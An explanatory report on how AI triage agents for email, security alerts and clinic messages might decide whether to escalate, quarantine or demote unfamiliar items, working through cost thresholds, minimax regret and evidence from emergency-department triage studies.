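# How AI triage agents should treat unfamiliar items whose importance they cannot judge

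## What a triage agent does, and what makes an item unfamiliar

Triage means sorting cases by urgency when nobody can attend to all of them at once. The word is most familiar from medicine, where an emergency department nurse decides who sees a doctor first. Email software has long done a limited form of triage. Spam filters remove junk, and since 2010 Gmail has also marked the messages it predicts the user will find important. A triage agent is an AI system that sorts incoming items on a person's behalf and decides what that person sees, and when. The items may be emails, patients' messages to a clinic, or security alerts about a company's network.

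The main difference between a triage agent and an older filter is how much the person still reads. Someone with a spam filter still reads through the inbox, while someone with a triage agent may open only what the agent passes on. The technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) describes making this shift in *Blame My AI Agent*. At first he kept checking his inbox alongside the agents, but a few months later he was content to leave it to them. An agent now maintains a checklist of the messages he needs to answer and by when.

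Siegler still refuses to let the agents write his replies, because he wants to know what goes out in his name. Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, similarly advises that giving Anthropic's Claude access to the inbox can help, but letting it send mail without approval could cause trouble. Sending is visible, so a user can insist on approving it. Sorting is harder to supervise this way, because users cannot approve leaving out a message they do not know has arrived.

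### Inbox agents in late 2026

Several large companies released personal agents with access to email during 2026. Meta launched Muse for adults in the United States in September, and sending email is among its simpler tasks, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) compares it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a user's email and calendar on command. OpenAI introduced its own agents, Dots, the same month, and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, describes assistants that take on "ongoing responsibilities" and "learn what matters to you".

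Google's counterpart is AI Inbox, a Gmail feature that uses Gemini models to write a briefing of to-dos and important messages. Google released it to paying individual subscribers first. Mehta (2026) reported in October, in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*, that it was reaching business accounts too, though only for English-speaking users in the United States.

Some users of these products still sort their own messages. Muse users, for example, can give the agent a dedicated email address and send it specific messages. *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) presents this as an alternative to giving the agent access to the whole inbox. The user has then already done the triage, and the agent receives only messages the user has seen.

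Some security teams and clinics delegate in much the same way. A security agent reads an alert, gathers the related records, and either closes the alert or passes it to a human analyst. Clinic software sorts the messages patients send through an online portal so that staff reach the urgent ones sooner. The analysts and clinic staff are professionals working through a queue, but they too may never look at most of what the agent sets aside.

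### An inbox with 200 messages a day

Suppose a woman who runs a small business receives 200 messages a day, and an agent has sorted them for the past year. About 190 resemble messages the agent has handled many times, such as newsletters, receipts, meeting invitations, customer questions, and long threads with her accountant. The other ten or so are unfamiliar, and today they include a letter from a court she has never dealt with, a first message from a stranger who wants to talk about her late uncle's house, and an alert, apparently from the company that hosts her website, in a format the agent has not seen before.

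Most of the ten are probably worthless. The court letter may be a scam, and the stranger may be selling something. But the agent has little with which to tell the worthless ones from the others, because such systems estimate importance from the user's past behavior. According to Google's help page, Gmail's importance markers depend on whom the user emails and how often, which messages she opens, replies to, stars, archives or deletes, and which keywords appear in the mail she usually reads. A stranger's first message has no history of opens or replies, so the agent can only compare its keywords with those in mail she has read before.

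AI Inbox uses similar evidence. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* explains that the feature identifies a user's "VIPs" from the people she emails frequently, her contacts list and relationships it can infer from the content of messages. A message's content can sometimes be enough to show that it is urgent, as in Google's examples of high-stakes items that should rise to the top, a bill due tomorrow and a dentist's reminder. The urgency of the note about the uncle's house is unclear, because it might concern an inheritance, a boundary dispute or a wish to buy old furniture.

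A large language model will have been trained on many legal documents, so it can recognise a court letter and summarise it competently. The letter can still be unfamiliar, because the model may have no basis for judging how much it matters to this particular person. Adam Wiggins, a software developer who built an email sorter for his own use, quotes Gmail's engineers, who wrote in 2010 that ranking by importance is harder than detecting spam because "users disagree on what is important". Almost everyone agrees about spam, so a filter can learn from millions of other people's mail. Importance depends on facts about one person's life, and a year of this woman's newsletters and receipts contains no information about courts.

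An unfamiliar item is one unlike those the agent was trained on or has handled, so the agent has little basis for estimating its importance. The agent will normally produce an estimate anyway.

### Three ways of not knowing

An agent that is unsure may be in any of three conditions, and a rule that deals with one can miss the others. The common advice that an agent should speak up when it is unsure doesn't distinguish them. The differences are easy to see in Wiggins's sorter because he prints the numbers behind its decisions.

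He labelled a few hundred of his own emails by hand as "priority", "fyi" or "ignore". For each email, the program computes an embedding, a list of a few thousand numbers that captures roughly what the text means, and adds a few facts such as whether he has ever written to the sender. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then turns weighted sums of these inputs into a probability for each of the three labels. The program applies the most probable label only if its probability is at least 0.5 and at least 0.2 above the runner-up's. Otherwise it skips the message, which a finished product would put in a "to review" category.

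**The agent is unsure of the category.** A photography studio that Wiggins had visited sent him a customer survey. The model gave it 0.45 for "ignore", 0.35 for "fyi" and 0.19 for "priority", which failed both tests, so the program skipped it. The survey was ordinary, and the agent knew the options and had relevant evidence for each, but the evidence was divided. Wiggins had corresponded with the studio, which made its mail look personal, and he had also dealt with its automated messages, which made it look like bulk mail.

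**An item's category can be clear even when its importance is not.** A payment confirmation from Pay.gov, a US government payment site, scored 0.59 for "fyi" and 0.23 for the next label. That passes both tests, and receipts usually do belong under "fyi". But this one was for a passport renewal, and Wiggins had labelled it "priority" because he needed to print it and include it with his application. He calls the model's answer a fair prediction, which seems right, since the program had no information that he needed to print this receipt. A rule that checks only for doubt about the category will miss cases like this.

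**The item is new in kind.** If the court letter arrived in the same program, the regression would multiply the letter's numbers by weights fitted to a few hundred older emails and return three probabilities that add up to one, as it does for every message. Nothing in the calculation measures how little the letter resembles those emails. The result might be an even split, in which case the program would skip the letter, or it might be 0.9 for "ignore" because some of the phrasing happens to be similar to that of mass mailings. Almost no evidence would support either result. Whether better methods can detect that an item is new is an empirical question, and a confidence score alone does not settle it.

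So Wiggins's threshold held back the survey, which hardly mattered, and let the passport receipt through. Whether it would hold back the court letter is largely a matter of chance.

A single message can fall under more than one of these headings. The court letter is new to the agent, it could be a summons or a fraud, and even a genuine summons might concern somebody else with the same name. But novelty makes the choice of policy hard. The agent can weigh two labels it understands when it sorts a survey, and it can give a receipt the priority receipts usually deserve and be right most of the time. It has no usual priority to rely on for its first letter from a court.

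### Escalate, quarantine, demote

An agent that cannot judge an item's importance still has to decide where to put it. It can follow one of three policies, which differ in what the user sees, when she sees it, and whether anyone can reverse the decision.

| Policy | What the user sees | When | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate: put the item before a person now | The item itself, through a notification or at the top of her list | At once | She can dismiss the item, but she cannot get the interruption back |
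| Quarantine: hold the item in a separate place for later review, with its fate undecided | A folder or a count of waiting items, and the items themselves once she opens it | At the next review | Yes, if the review comes before any deadline in the item |
| Demote: rank, file or close the item so that she will probably never look at it | Nothing, unless she goes searching | Probably never | In principle, while a copy exists; in practice she has no reason to look |

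An agent can escalate an item without believing that it is important. It can show her the court letter and tell her that it has no basis for ranking it. Similarly, an agent may demote an item it cannot place just because most such items have turned out to be junk, without believing that this one is worthless.

Whether an item is quarantined or demoted depends as much on the user as on the software. A spam folder keeps mail separate, intact and retrievable, so it works as a quarantine for someone who checks it every Friday, but the messages are effectively lost if the user never opens it. The review rate, which is the share of quarantined items that someone examines in time, determines which it is. Wiggins's "to review" category would be a quarantine only while he kept reviewing it.

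Daily summaries, like those Siegler has his agents prepare each morning, make the timing slightly less clear-cut. A message named in the summary reaches the user a few hours late, which for most purposes is still escalation. If the user reads only that nine messages are waiting in a folder because the agent could not place them, the agent has quarantined them and added a reminder. If the summary omits a message and the user reads nothing else, the agent has in effect demoted it.

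The agent cannot avoid this choice by declining to rank the item. In an ordinary inbox, a new message starts at the top, so the owner might notice the court letter before the next day's 200 messages covered it. Once she reads from the agent's list instead, a message missing from the list in effect ranks below everything on it. Leaving the letter untouched in the inbox therefore demotes it, even though the agent has taken no action and its log may show no decision.

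Some of this sinking happens before any ranking begins. Google says on its help page that AI Inbox draws only on messages in Gmail's "Primary" tab, leaves out spam and anything the user has archived, deleted, muted or snoozed, and does not support attachments or encrypted email. These limits are sensible for ordinary mail, but courts and solicitors often put the substance of a letter in an attachment under a one-line covering note, which is then presumably all the feature has to go on. If an earlier filter has put the message under "Promotions", AI Inbox will not use it at all.

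### Errors in both directions, and a limit on attention

The names for the two mistakes come from emergency medicine. Undertriage is treating an important item as unimportant, and overtriage is the reverse. Filing away the court letter is undertriage if the summons is real, and sending a notification about the photography survey is overtriage. Both terms describe the outcome, regardless of what the agent could reasonably have known, so the passport receipt counts as undertriage even though the prediction was fair. A quarantined item counts as neither while its outcome is undecided, but it becomes undertriage if it was important and nobody looked at it in time.

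An agent could eliminate undertriage by escalating all 200 messages, but the woman would then have the same inbox as before. She has an agent because her attention budget, the number of items she can properly examine in a given time, is much smaller than 200. If she has half an hour a day and needs a minute and a half to read each message and decide what to do about it, her budget is twenty messages a day. Escalating all ten unfamiliar messages would use half of that, leaving room for only ten that the agent has good grounds to think important. If the agent quarantined the unfamiliar messages instead, she would need the same fifteen minutes on a later day to review them with equal care.

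## What a miss, an interruption and a delay cost

Whether the agent should show its owner the court letter depends on how much each possible mistake would harm her. The relevant theory covers when a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, should decline to sort one. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957, and Chow published its best-known form in 1970. The classifier estimates the probability of each label and picks the most probable one. If that probability is below a threshold, the classifier leaves the item to someone else.

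### The escalation threshold

The threshold follows from two costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive it for agents built on language models. Escalating costs the person a fixed amount of effort, c. Acting alone costs nothing if the agent is right and a larger amount, L, if it is wrong. If p is the agent's probability of being right, acting alone costs (1 − p) × L on average. The agent should therefore escalate whenever (1 − p) × L is greater than c, or equivalently whenever

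p < 1 − c/L.

If a mistake is four times as bad as a question, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 75% sure. At a ratio of 100 to 1, it must be at least 99% sure, so it may file an item away only if the chance that the item matters is no more than 1%. Wiggins's sorter needed a probability of only 0.5, plus a margin over the runner-up. By this formula, 0.5 is the right threshold when misfiling a message is twice as bad as having to look at it.

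The agent only needs to know which side of the threshold a probability is on, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where it makes no difference whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. This helps somewhat at low cost ratios but very little at high ones. Even an agent that had sorted 300 similar items without a mistake could only just rule out an error rate above 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, and for an unfamiliar item the agent has no such record to use.

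The formula also assumes that the person will answer correctly. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops that assumption. It studies a small model that can hand a task to a stronger one, but the arithmetic is the same for a human helper. If the helper is right with probability q, the threshold becomes q − c/L. If the owner, reading quickly between customers, judges such letters correctly 95% of the time, the threshold at 100 to 1 falls from 99% to 94%, because asking someone who may also be wrong helps less.

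### What a biased estimate does

All of this requires calibrated confidence, meaning that the agent is correct on about 90% of the items it is 90% sure about. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also find that if the agent's estimates are too high by a constant μ, it acts as though the threshold were lower by μ, and that the expected cost rises as the bias grows in either direction.

How much this matters depends heavily on the cost ratio. If an agent overestimates its chance of being right by five percentage points, then at 4 to 1 it starts acting alone when its true chance is 70% instead of 75%, and the expected cost of acting is 1.2 times that of asking. At 100 to 1 it starts at 94% instead of 99%, and the expected cost of acting is six times that of asking. An agent that underestimates its chance by five points would need a true probability of 104% before it acted at 100 to 1, so it would escalate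 everything and be useless as a filter. At that ratio, underestimating by slightly more than one point would have the same effect.

Real errors are rarely this uniform. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An inbox agent might then need more confidence to file a message under "ignore" than under "fyi". Shaikh proves that the calibration of the agent's confidence limits the excess cost of its decisions. He argues that better calibration therefore matters more than a cleverer rule for handing over, and that the most damaging cases are confident errors. The court letter that scores 0.9 for "ignore" would be one of these.

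### Coverage and risk

Many people could not express the harm of a missed summons in minutes. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that costs are hard to state when errors and rejections come in different units, and they analyse two alternatives that avoid the problem. Both use coverage, the share of items the classifier decides for itself, and selective risk, its average loss on those items.

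A user can set a maximum risk and ask for as much coverage as possible, or set a minimum coverage and ask for as little risk as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that both versions, and Chow's version with explicit costs, lead to the same kind of strategy. The classifier decides an item when its expected loss on that item is below a threshold and declines when the loss is above it. Exact ties sometimes need a coin toss. The three versions differ only in how the threshold is chosen.

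The business owner can therefore say "I can look at ten uncertain messages a day" without putting a price on anything. With 200 messages a day, coverage is then 95%. Suppose the agent has a 0.2% chance of missorting each of the 190 familiar messages and a 5% chance of missorting each of the ten unfamiliar ones. If it decides all 200, it makes 0.88 errors a day on average. If it hands over the ten unfamiliar messages, it makes 0.38, and its selective risk falls from 0.44% to 0.2%. Handing over ten familiar messages as well would take as much of her time again but prevent only another 0.02 errors a day.

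This works only if the agent can rank its items correctly by risk. Franc and colleagues show that a correct ranking is enough, since a threshold can then separate the items to sort from those to decline. But if the agent ranks the court letter among the safest items in the inbox, she would have to read nearly everything before she reached it. In the terms of *Classification with Reject Option*, declining to sort the photography survey would be ambiguity rejection, and declining the court letter would be novelty rejection. A threshold on the highest probability suits only ambiguity rejection.

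### Three policies priced in minutes

Chow's rule compares deciding with declining to decide. A triage agent can also quarantine an item for later review, so the effect of delay must be counted too. Suppose that escalating an item takes 1 minute of the owner's time and that missing an important one loses her 100 minutes. Suppose also that reviewing a quarantined item takes 0.2 minutes, because she skims the whole folder in one sitting, and that if the item is important, the delay loses her another 10 minutes.

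Let p be the probability that the item is important. The expected cost is 1 for escalation, 100p for demotion and 0.2 + 10p for quarantine.

| Chance that the item is important | Escalate | Quarantine | Demote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.7 | 5 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.2 | 10 |

Quarantine and demotion have the same expected loss when 100p = 0.2 + 10p, or when p is about 0.22%. Quarantine and escalation have the same expected loss when 0.2 + 10p = 1, or when p is 8%. So the agent should demote an item when p is below 0.22%, quarantine it when p is between 0.22% and 8%, and escalate it when p is above 8%. Without quarantine, the agent would switch from demotion to escalation at 1%, which is also where quarantine saves the most time, 0.7 minutes per item.

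The review cost of 0.2 minutes is the figure most open to challenge. It means twelve seconds per message, and the calculation assumes that she recognises every important message in that time. If she instead gave each quarantined message the same full minute as an escalated one, quarantine would cost 1 + 10p, which is more than escalation for any item that could matter. In general, quarantine is the cheapest option for some range of p only if two fractions add up to less than one: the cost of a review divided by the cost of an interruption, and the cost of a delay divided by the cost of a miss. Here they are 0.2 and 0.1. (Both figures assume that she does open the folder.)

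In the late 1990s, researchers at Microsoft built a system that weighed these costs for email. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013) describes how it compared the expected cost of interrupting a user with the expected cost of leaving a new email until she would have looked anyway. The cost of interrupting depended on what she was doing, which the system inferred from her calendar, her typing and the sounds in her office. The cost of waiting was the expected delay multiplied by the rate at which the message lost value. The system was meant to alert her only when waiting would cost more than interrupting.

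Their model supports assigning a low review cost to batches. When several messages share one alert, the agent can add up their benefits and subtract the cost of a single, somewhat longer interruption.

The harm from a delay also depends on how often the user checks the inbox. Horvitz and colleagues could rely on users to open their inboxes regularly without prompting, so an alert only meant that a message was read some hours sooner. An owner who reads only what her agent passes on may never open the inbox, so the same alert is worth far more to her.

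If the loss grows at a constant five minutes a day, the 10 minutes in the example represent two days' delay. A constant rate is plausible for a customer's question, but delaying a court letter loses almost nothing until the deadline and nearly everything afterwards. For such a letter, an average loss of 10 minutes means roughly a one in ten chance that the deadline passes before she reviews the folder. Reviewing the folder more often is then the most direct way to reduce the loss from quarantine.

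### When the probability is unknown

So far we have assumed that the agent knows p. For the stranger's note about the uncle's house, it might only be able to justify a range, say from 0.1% to 10%, and each of the three policies has the lowest expected loss somewhere in that range.

Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) sets out three ways to choose in this position. The first is to put a subjective probability on each possibility and minimise the expected cost. Because all three costs in the example rise linearly with p, only the average p would matter, and the agent would choose quarantine for any average between 0.22% and 8%. But an agent that has never handled anything similar may have no good reason to prefer one average to another.

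The second is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. When p is 10%, escalation loses 1 minute, quarantine 1.2 and demotion 10, so escalation is the maximin choice.

The third is minimax regret, which means choosing the action whose largest regret is smallest. An action's regret is the gap between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances. Manski has shown that for a choice between two treatments based on sample data, regret equals the probability of choosing wrongly multiplied by the resulting loss. Regret therefore takes into account both kinds of error and the size of the loss from each.

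- Escalation has its largest regret at 0.1%, where it costs 1 minute and demotion would have cost 0.1. The regret is 0.9.
- Quarantine has its largest regret at 10%, where it costs 1.2 and escalation would have cost 1. The regret is 0.2.
- Demotion also has its largest regret at 10%, where it costs 10 and escalation would have cost 1. The regret is 9.

Minimax regret therefore favours quarantine, by a wide margin. Maximin disagrees because it ignores how much escalation wastes when the item is probably junk.

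This result depends on p being at most 10%. If p could be as high as 17%, the largest regret of quarantine would reach 0.9, the same as for escalation. If p could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, the largest regrets would be 1 for escalation, 9.2 for quarantine and 99 for demotion. At least with these values for a miss, an interruption and a delay, an agent should quarantine the item if it has a rough idea of p and escalate it if it has none.

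The result also reverses when a delay is as bad as a miss, as with a bank's request to confirm a suspicious payment within the hour or an alert about an intruder already inside a network. Quarantine then has an expected loss of 0.2 + 100p, which is 0.2 more than demotion at every value of p. Its largest regret is 9.2, while escalation's is still 0.9. With p between 0.1% and 10%, escalation has the smaller maximum regret once the loss from a delay exceeds 17 minutes, well below the 100 minutes for a miss.

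Manski also considers splitting a population between two treatments, which reduces the largest regret because the decision maker no longer risks everything on one. The same reasoning applies to a stream of unfamiliar items that share an unknown p. With the original loss values, escalating about one in eleven items and quarantining the rest lowers the largest average regret from 0.2 to 0.18. This reduction is small, but the agent would also learn sooner from the escalated items what such messages tend to contain.

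### When the loss is unknown

The 100 minutes was also a guess. If a delay always loses a tenth as much time as a miss, the choice depends only on p multiplied by the time lost to a miss. Quarantine has the lowest expected loss when that product is between about 0.22 and 8 minutes. For an item with a 1% chance of being important, that means a miss would lose between 22 and 800 minutes (about 13 hours). Above that range, the agent should interrupt. A contested inheritance could easily take more than 13 hours to put right.

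Averages become unreliable when a few losses are vastly larger than the rest. Suppose nine in ten missed items each cause a loss of 10 minutes, nine in a hundred a loss of 100, nine in a thousand a loss of 1,000, and so on. Each level adds 9 minutes to the average, so the average depends on the largest possible loss. If that is a million minutes, or roughly eight years of full-time work, there are six levels and the average is about 54 minutes. But someone who had missed 50 such items would more likely than not have seen no loss above 100 minutes, and would put the average at about 19, little more than a third of the true figure.

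Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed or fat-tailed. The economist Martin Weitzman made them central to the debate on climate policy. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argues that when we are uncertain about the structure of a problem, we should give extreme losses a higher probability, even after learning from data. This matters most when prior knowledge cannot put a narrow enough limit on the damage.

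An inbox is a milder case because one person's losses are limited. Still, an agent that estimates the harm from a miss using only the misses its user has noticed will usually underestimate it. Treating the expected loss as unlimited doesn't help either, because that would justify interrupting her for every message with any chance of mattering, including spam.

Asking the user for a threshold may not solve the problem. Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to treat a patient for tuberculosis without a conclusive test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies that compared doctors' stated thresholds with thresholds calculated from the harms and benefits. The calculations favored treatment once the probability of TB reached about 2–3%, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. One explanation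 is that they give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by not treating. The owner of an inbox has a similar reason to set her threshold too high, since she notices every interruption but may never hear about a miss.

The threshold shouldn't be the same for every item. In one of the reviewed studies, clinicians in South Africa judged hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. Their decisions implied a treatment threshold of 79.6% for a stable hospital patient and 3.4% for an unstable one, for whom waiting was more dangerous.

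### Whether imagined disasters should decide

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule of avoiding the worst case, in general, "a terrible idea for regulatory policy". The objection applies with some force to a triage agent that follows this rule instead of using these estimates. With enough imagination, almost any unfamiliar message could be the one that makes the owner lose her business. The agent would escalate them all, and its decisions would depend on how inventive it was.

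Still, the rule has serious defenders, who limit when it applies. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, starts from three conditions set out by the philosopher John Rawls: probabilities must be unavailable or very unreliable, the chooser must care little about what she gives up by playing safe, and the other options must have possible outcomes she could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible. Sunstein accepts that the rule can make sense when nobody can assign probabilities, depending on how bad the worst case is and how much is lost by avoiding it.

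The second condition nearly holds for a single message, because a minute is not much to give up. It fails for the whole inbox, because ten escalations a day may displace an important message. Sunstein makes the same point about precautions that create uncertain risks of their own. If the agent escalates everything, the worst case is that she stops reading carefully and overlooks the court letter in front of her.

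Gardiner's condition would be a partial repair. The agent would escalate an unfamiliar item only if it could name a realistic way for the item to matter, such as a legal deadline or a payment about to leave an account. This would work for the court letter, less well for the note about the uncle's house, and not at all for a threat the agent cannot conceive of. Manski states that decision theory starts from a list of possible states of the world and leaves out the "unknown unknowns" that are not on it. A credibility test therefore removes imagined disasters, but also some real ones that the agent failed to imagine.

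Sunstein also argues, more usefully here, that complete ignorance is rare and that people can often put limits on a probability even if they know nothing about where it lies between them. Sometimes those limits are enough to choose a policy. If past reviews showed that between 0.5% and 5% of unfamiliar messages were important, quarantine would be the best policy throughout that range. Treating every possibility as equally likely, which Sunstein calls essentially arbitrary, would instead mean giving each unfamiliar message a 50% chance of being important and sending them all to the owner.

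### One more check before choosing

The agent can often narrow the range on its own. It could look up the court's case number, check whether the website's host really sent such an alert, or ask the stranger what he wants to discuss.

Medicine has a formal account of when a check like this is worthwhile. As de Rooij and colleagues explain, Pauker and Kassirer replaced the single threshold for treatment with two. Below the lower threshold, the disease would be too unlikely to treat even after a positive test, and above the upper one, it would be likely enough to treat even after a negative test. The result can change the decision only when the probability of disease lies between the two, and that range is narrower if the test is costly or harmful.

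Suppose a lookup takes none of the owner's time and correctly classifies 90% of important items and 90% of unimportant ones. The agent escalates the item if the lookup finds it important and demotes it otherwise. The average loss for an important item is then 10.9 minutes, because the agent escalates nine in ten at 1 minute each and misses one in ten at 100 minutes each. The average loss for an unimportant item is 0.1 minutes. The expected loss is 0.1 + 10.8p minutes, which is lower than the loss from either escalating or demoting immediately for any p between about 0.11% and 8.3%. It is also lower than the loss from quarantine wherever quarantine was the best policy. If each lookup took even 12 seconds of her time, most of this advantage would disappear.

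Without a lookup, the agent would quarantine an item with a 1% chance of being important. A positive lookup raises the chance to about 8.3%, just enough to escalate, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.11%, low enough to demote. The average over both results is still 1%. Shaikh stresses this point because people often misread it. New evidence does not change what the agent should expect on average, but it is valuable because the agent can act differently on each result.

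Looking something up is usually safer than asking the sender. A question takes time to answer and goes out in the owner's name, and if the sender is a fraudster, it confirms that somebody reads the address. For a new kind of item, the 90% is probably too high, because the agent may not know which fact to look up or how to read the result.

Doubt about p itself can shift both thresholds. Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, model a doctor who is unsure which of two disease probabilities is correct and dislikes that uncertainty. This doctor starts both testing and immediate treatment at lower levels of suspicion, and the range in which she tests may become wider or narrower. A cautious owner would similarly want her agent to check some items it would otherwise have demoted, and to immediately escalate some it would otherwise have checked.

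Sometimes the best source of help is something other than the owner. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* that an agent should seek help when the help is likely to improve the result, rather than whenever its confidence is low. They tested a method based on this principle in four settings, including database queries and medical diagnosis with follow-up questions. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the method asked for help far less often than the model did on its own judgment, and it missed no more of the cases where help would have mattered. In the inbox, the owner could identify the right place for the passport receipt at a glance, even though the sorter was already fairly confident about it. The alert in an unknown format may mean as little to her as it does to the sorter, and both would probably learn more from the hosting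 company's status page.

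## The case for escalating unfamiliar items

The arithmetic above favoured escalation when the agent has no idea how likely an item is to matter, or when a delay would do nearly as much harm as a miss. Many unfamiliar items meet at least one of these conditions, which is the main reason to escalate them by default.

Suppose the agent shows the owner a letter that turns out to be from a furniture dealer. She loses a minute and can tell the agent to file the next one. If the agent files away a court summons, the court may rule against her because she never responded. She would then need a lawyer to try to undo the ruling, and the attempt might fail. She also can't correct the agent, because she doesn't know it made a decision.

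She also tends to have facts that the agent lacks. She knows whether her uncle left a will, whether his neighbours were arguing about the fence, and which former supplier might be angry enough to sue. Nobody writes such things down for an email agent in advance. If the agent escalates the letter, she can settle at a glance a question that the agent could not settle by rereading it.

It is close to impossible for an agent to build a record that would justify letting it decide rare and serious items alone, because it sees too few of them. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) calculates how much evidence would certify that a system choosing clinical actions from medical images rarely does harm. To certify a harm rate of at most 1% in severe COVID-19 cases, the system would need at least 1,233 such cases without an error, and the dataset had 366. An agent working for our business owner might see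 only two court letters in ten years.

The argument is weaker where the owner knows no more than the agent does, as with the alert from her website's host.

### What emergency medicine does when in doubt

Clinical triage is the main precedent for escalating under uncertainty. In the United States, the 2011 national guidelines for ambulance crews ended their list of criteria with "When in doubt, transport to a trauma center", and the 2021 revision has a similar instruction for crews who are concerned about a patient. The American College of Surgeons has long advised trauma systems to accept overtriage of roughly 25–35% in order to keep undertriage below 5%. These targets clearly imply that missing a severe injury is much worse than making an unneeded trip to a trauma center, though they don't give an exact ratio because systems calculate the rates in several ways.

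Most American triage nurses use the five-level Emergency Severity Index. Its handbook describes a high-risk patient as one to whom the nurse would give her last open bed. This test is more demanding than "when in doubt" because it makes the nurse consider what else she could do with the bed.

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the triage level nurses assigned with the care patients went on to need, across 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. It estimates that nurses overtriaged 28.9% of visits and undertriaged 3.3%, or almost nine overtriaged visits for each undertriaged one.

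These judgments are made in hindsight. A level II or III patient counts as overtriaged if she used fewer than two types of resource, such as blood tests and X-rays, even if her symptoms would have worried any competent nurse. When Sax and colleagues counted only the more serious discrepancies, about 7% of all visits involved overtriage and 1.1% undertriage, so overtriage was still more than six times as common.

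So American emergency departments lean strongly towards caution, but the index still identified only 66% of critically ill patients as high-priority. Nurses put 61% of all visits in the middle category, level III. Most emergency patients are not critically ill, so an undertriage rate of 3.3% across all visits, which is close to the trauma target, can hide a high rate among those who are.

Some of the missed patients had warning signs that the nurse could have found. Using the same data, Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, points out that nurses undertriaged patients who had recently been in intensive care 37% more often, even though the stay was in their charts. In the largest group of undertriaged visits, patients were placed at level III when they should have been at level II. The drug most often involved in these cases was concentrated glucose, which treats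 dangerously low blood sugar, and more than half of the patients who received it were taking insulin or a similar medicine. A finger-prick test and a look at the medication list might have caught many of them. In these cases, at least, a simple check would probably have done more good than a general instruction to be cautious.

Basu also worries about the woman who can say only that she feels "just off". She is the patient most like an unfamiliar item, since nothing she describes matches a known emergency. A rule to triage upward when in doubt helps her only if the nurse realizes they are unsure.

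Unlike a demoted item in an inbox, an undertriaged patient is still in the building and a clinician will normally see her, though the wait can kill her. In this report's terms, level III is closer to quarantine with a very high review rate than to demotion. The precedent is therefore strong evidence against letting an agent bury an item it does not understand, but weaker evidence for interrupting the owner at once, because emergency departments make most patients wait.

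### How AI triage systems err

The case for escalation would be stronger if AI systems could catch more serious cases while raising only a modest number of extra alarms. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage and projected the effect of AI assistance on 10,000 emergency department visits. In their scenarios, clinicians would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses and deal with 45 to 120 more false escalations.

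That is between one and ten extra false alarms for each critical case caught, depending on how the ends of the two ranges are paired. Almost anyone would accept this exchange for a critical illness, and so would the owner if a miss were 100 times as bad for her as an interruption. But the figures depend on assumed rates of illness and assumed thresholds, and nobody has observed these figures in a working department. Ashour and El-Banna warn that a model's ability to rank patients does not show that it beats current practice at the threshold a hospital would use.

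Few studies report results from ordinary clinics. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for prospective studies with real patients and found four. Undertriage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and overtriage from 8% to 29%. All four tools followed fixed rules or decision trees, so these results may not carry over to agents built on language models.

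Much of the spread in undertriage comes from definitions. The study with the 2% rate counted only missed urgent cases that could have led to harm. The one with 17.2% counted any advice less urgent than the nurse's, and its case-by-case review of 21 critical assessments found none that had compromised a patient's safety. None of the four studies followed patients over time to see who came to harm. Anyone who sets a target for undertriage has to define a miss first, and defining one is at least as hard for an inbox.

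There is more evidence on language models, but it comes from more artificial tests. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the records of 39,375 patients from a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, and compared their answers with the level an emergency physician had assigned at the time. On average, all seven rated patients as more urgent than the physician had. The best agreement was moderate, at 0.467 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreements may have been the physician's mistakes, because the models were compared with the physician's judgment and not with patients' outcomes. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, were from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

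The models were much better at recognising what kind of problem a patient had than how urgent it was. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.87 out of 1 at picking out patients for the eye clinic, but 0.19 for the shock room, where the sickest patients go. Wiggins's sorter showed the same gap when it correctly recognised a receipt but had no way to determine that the receipt mattered.

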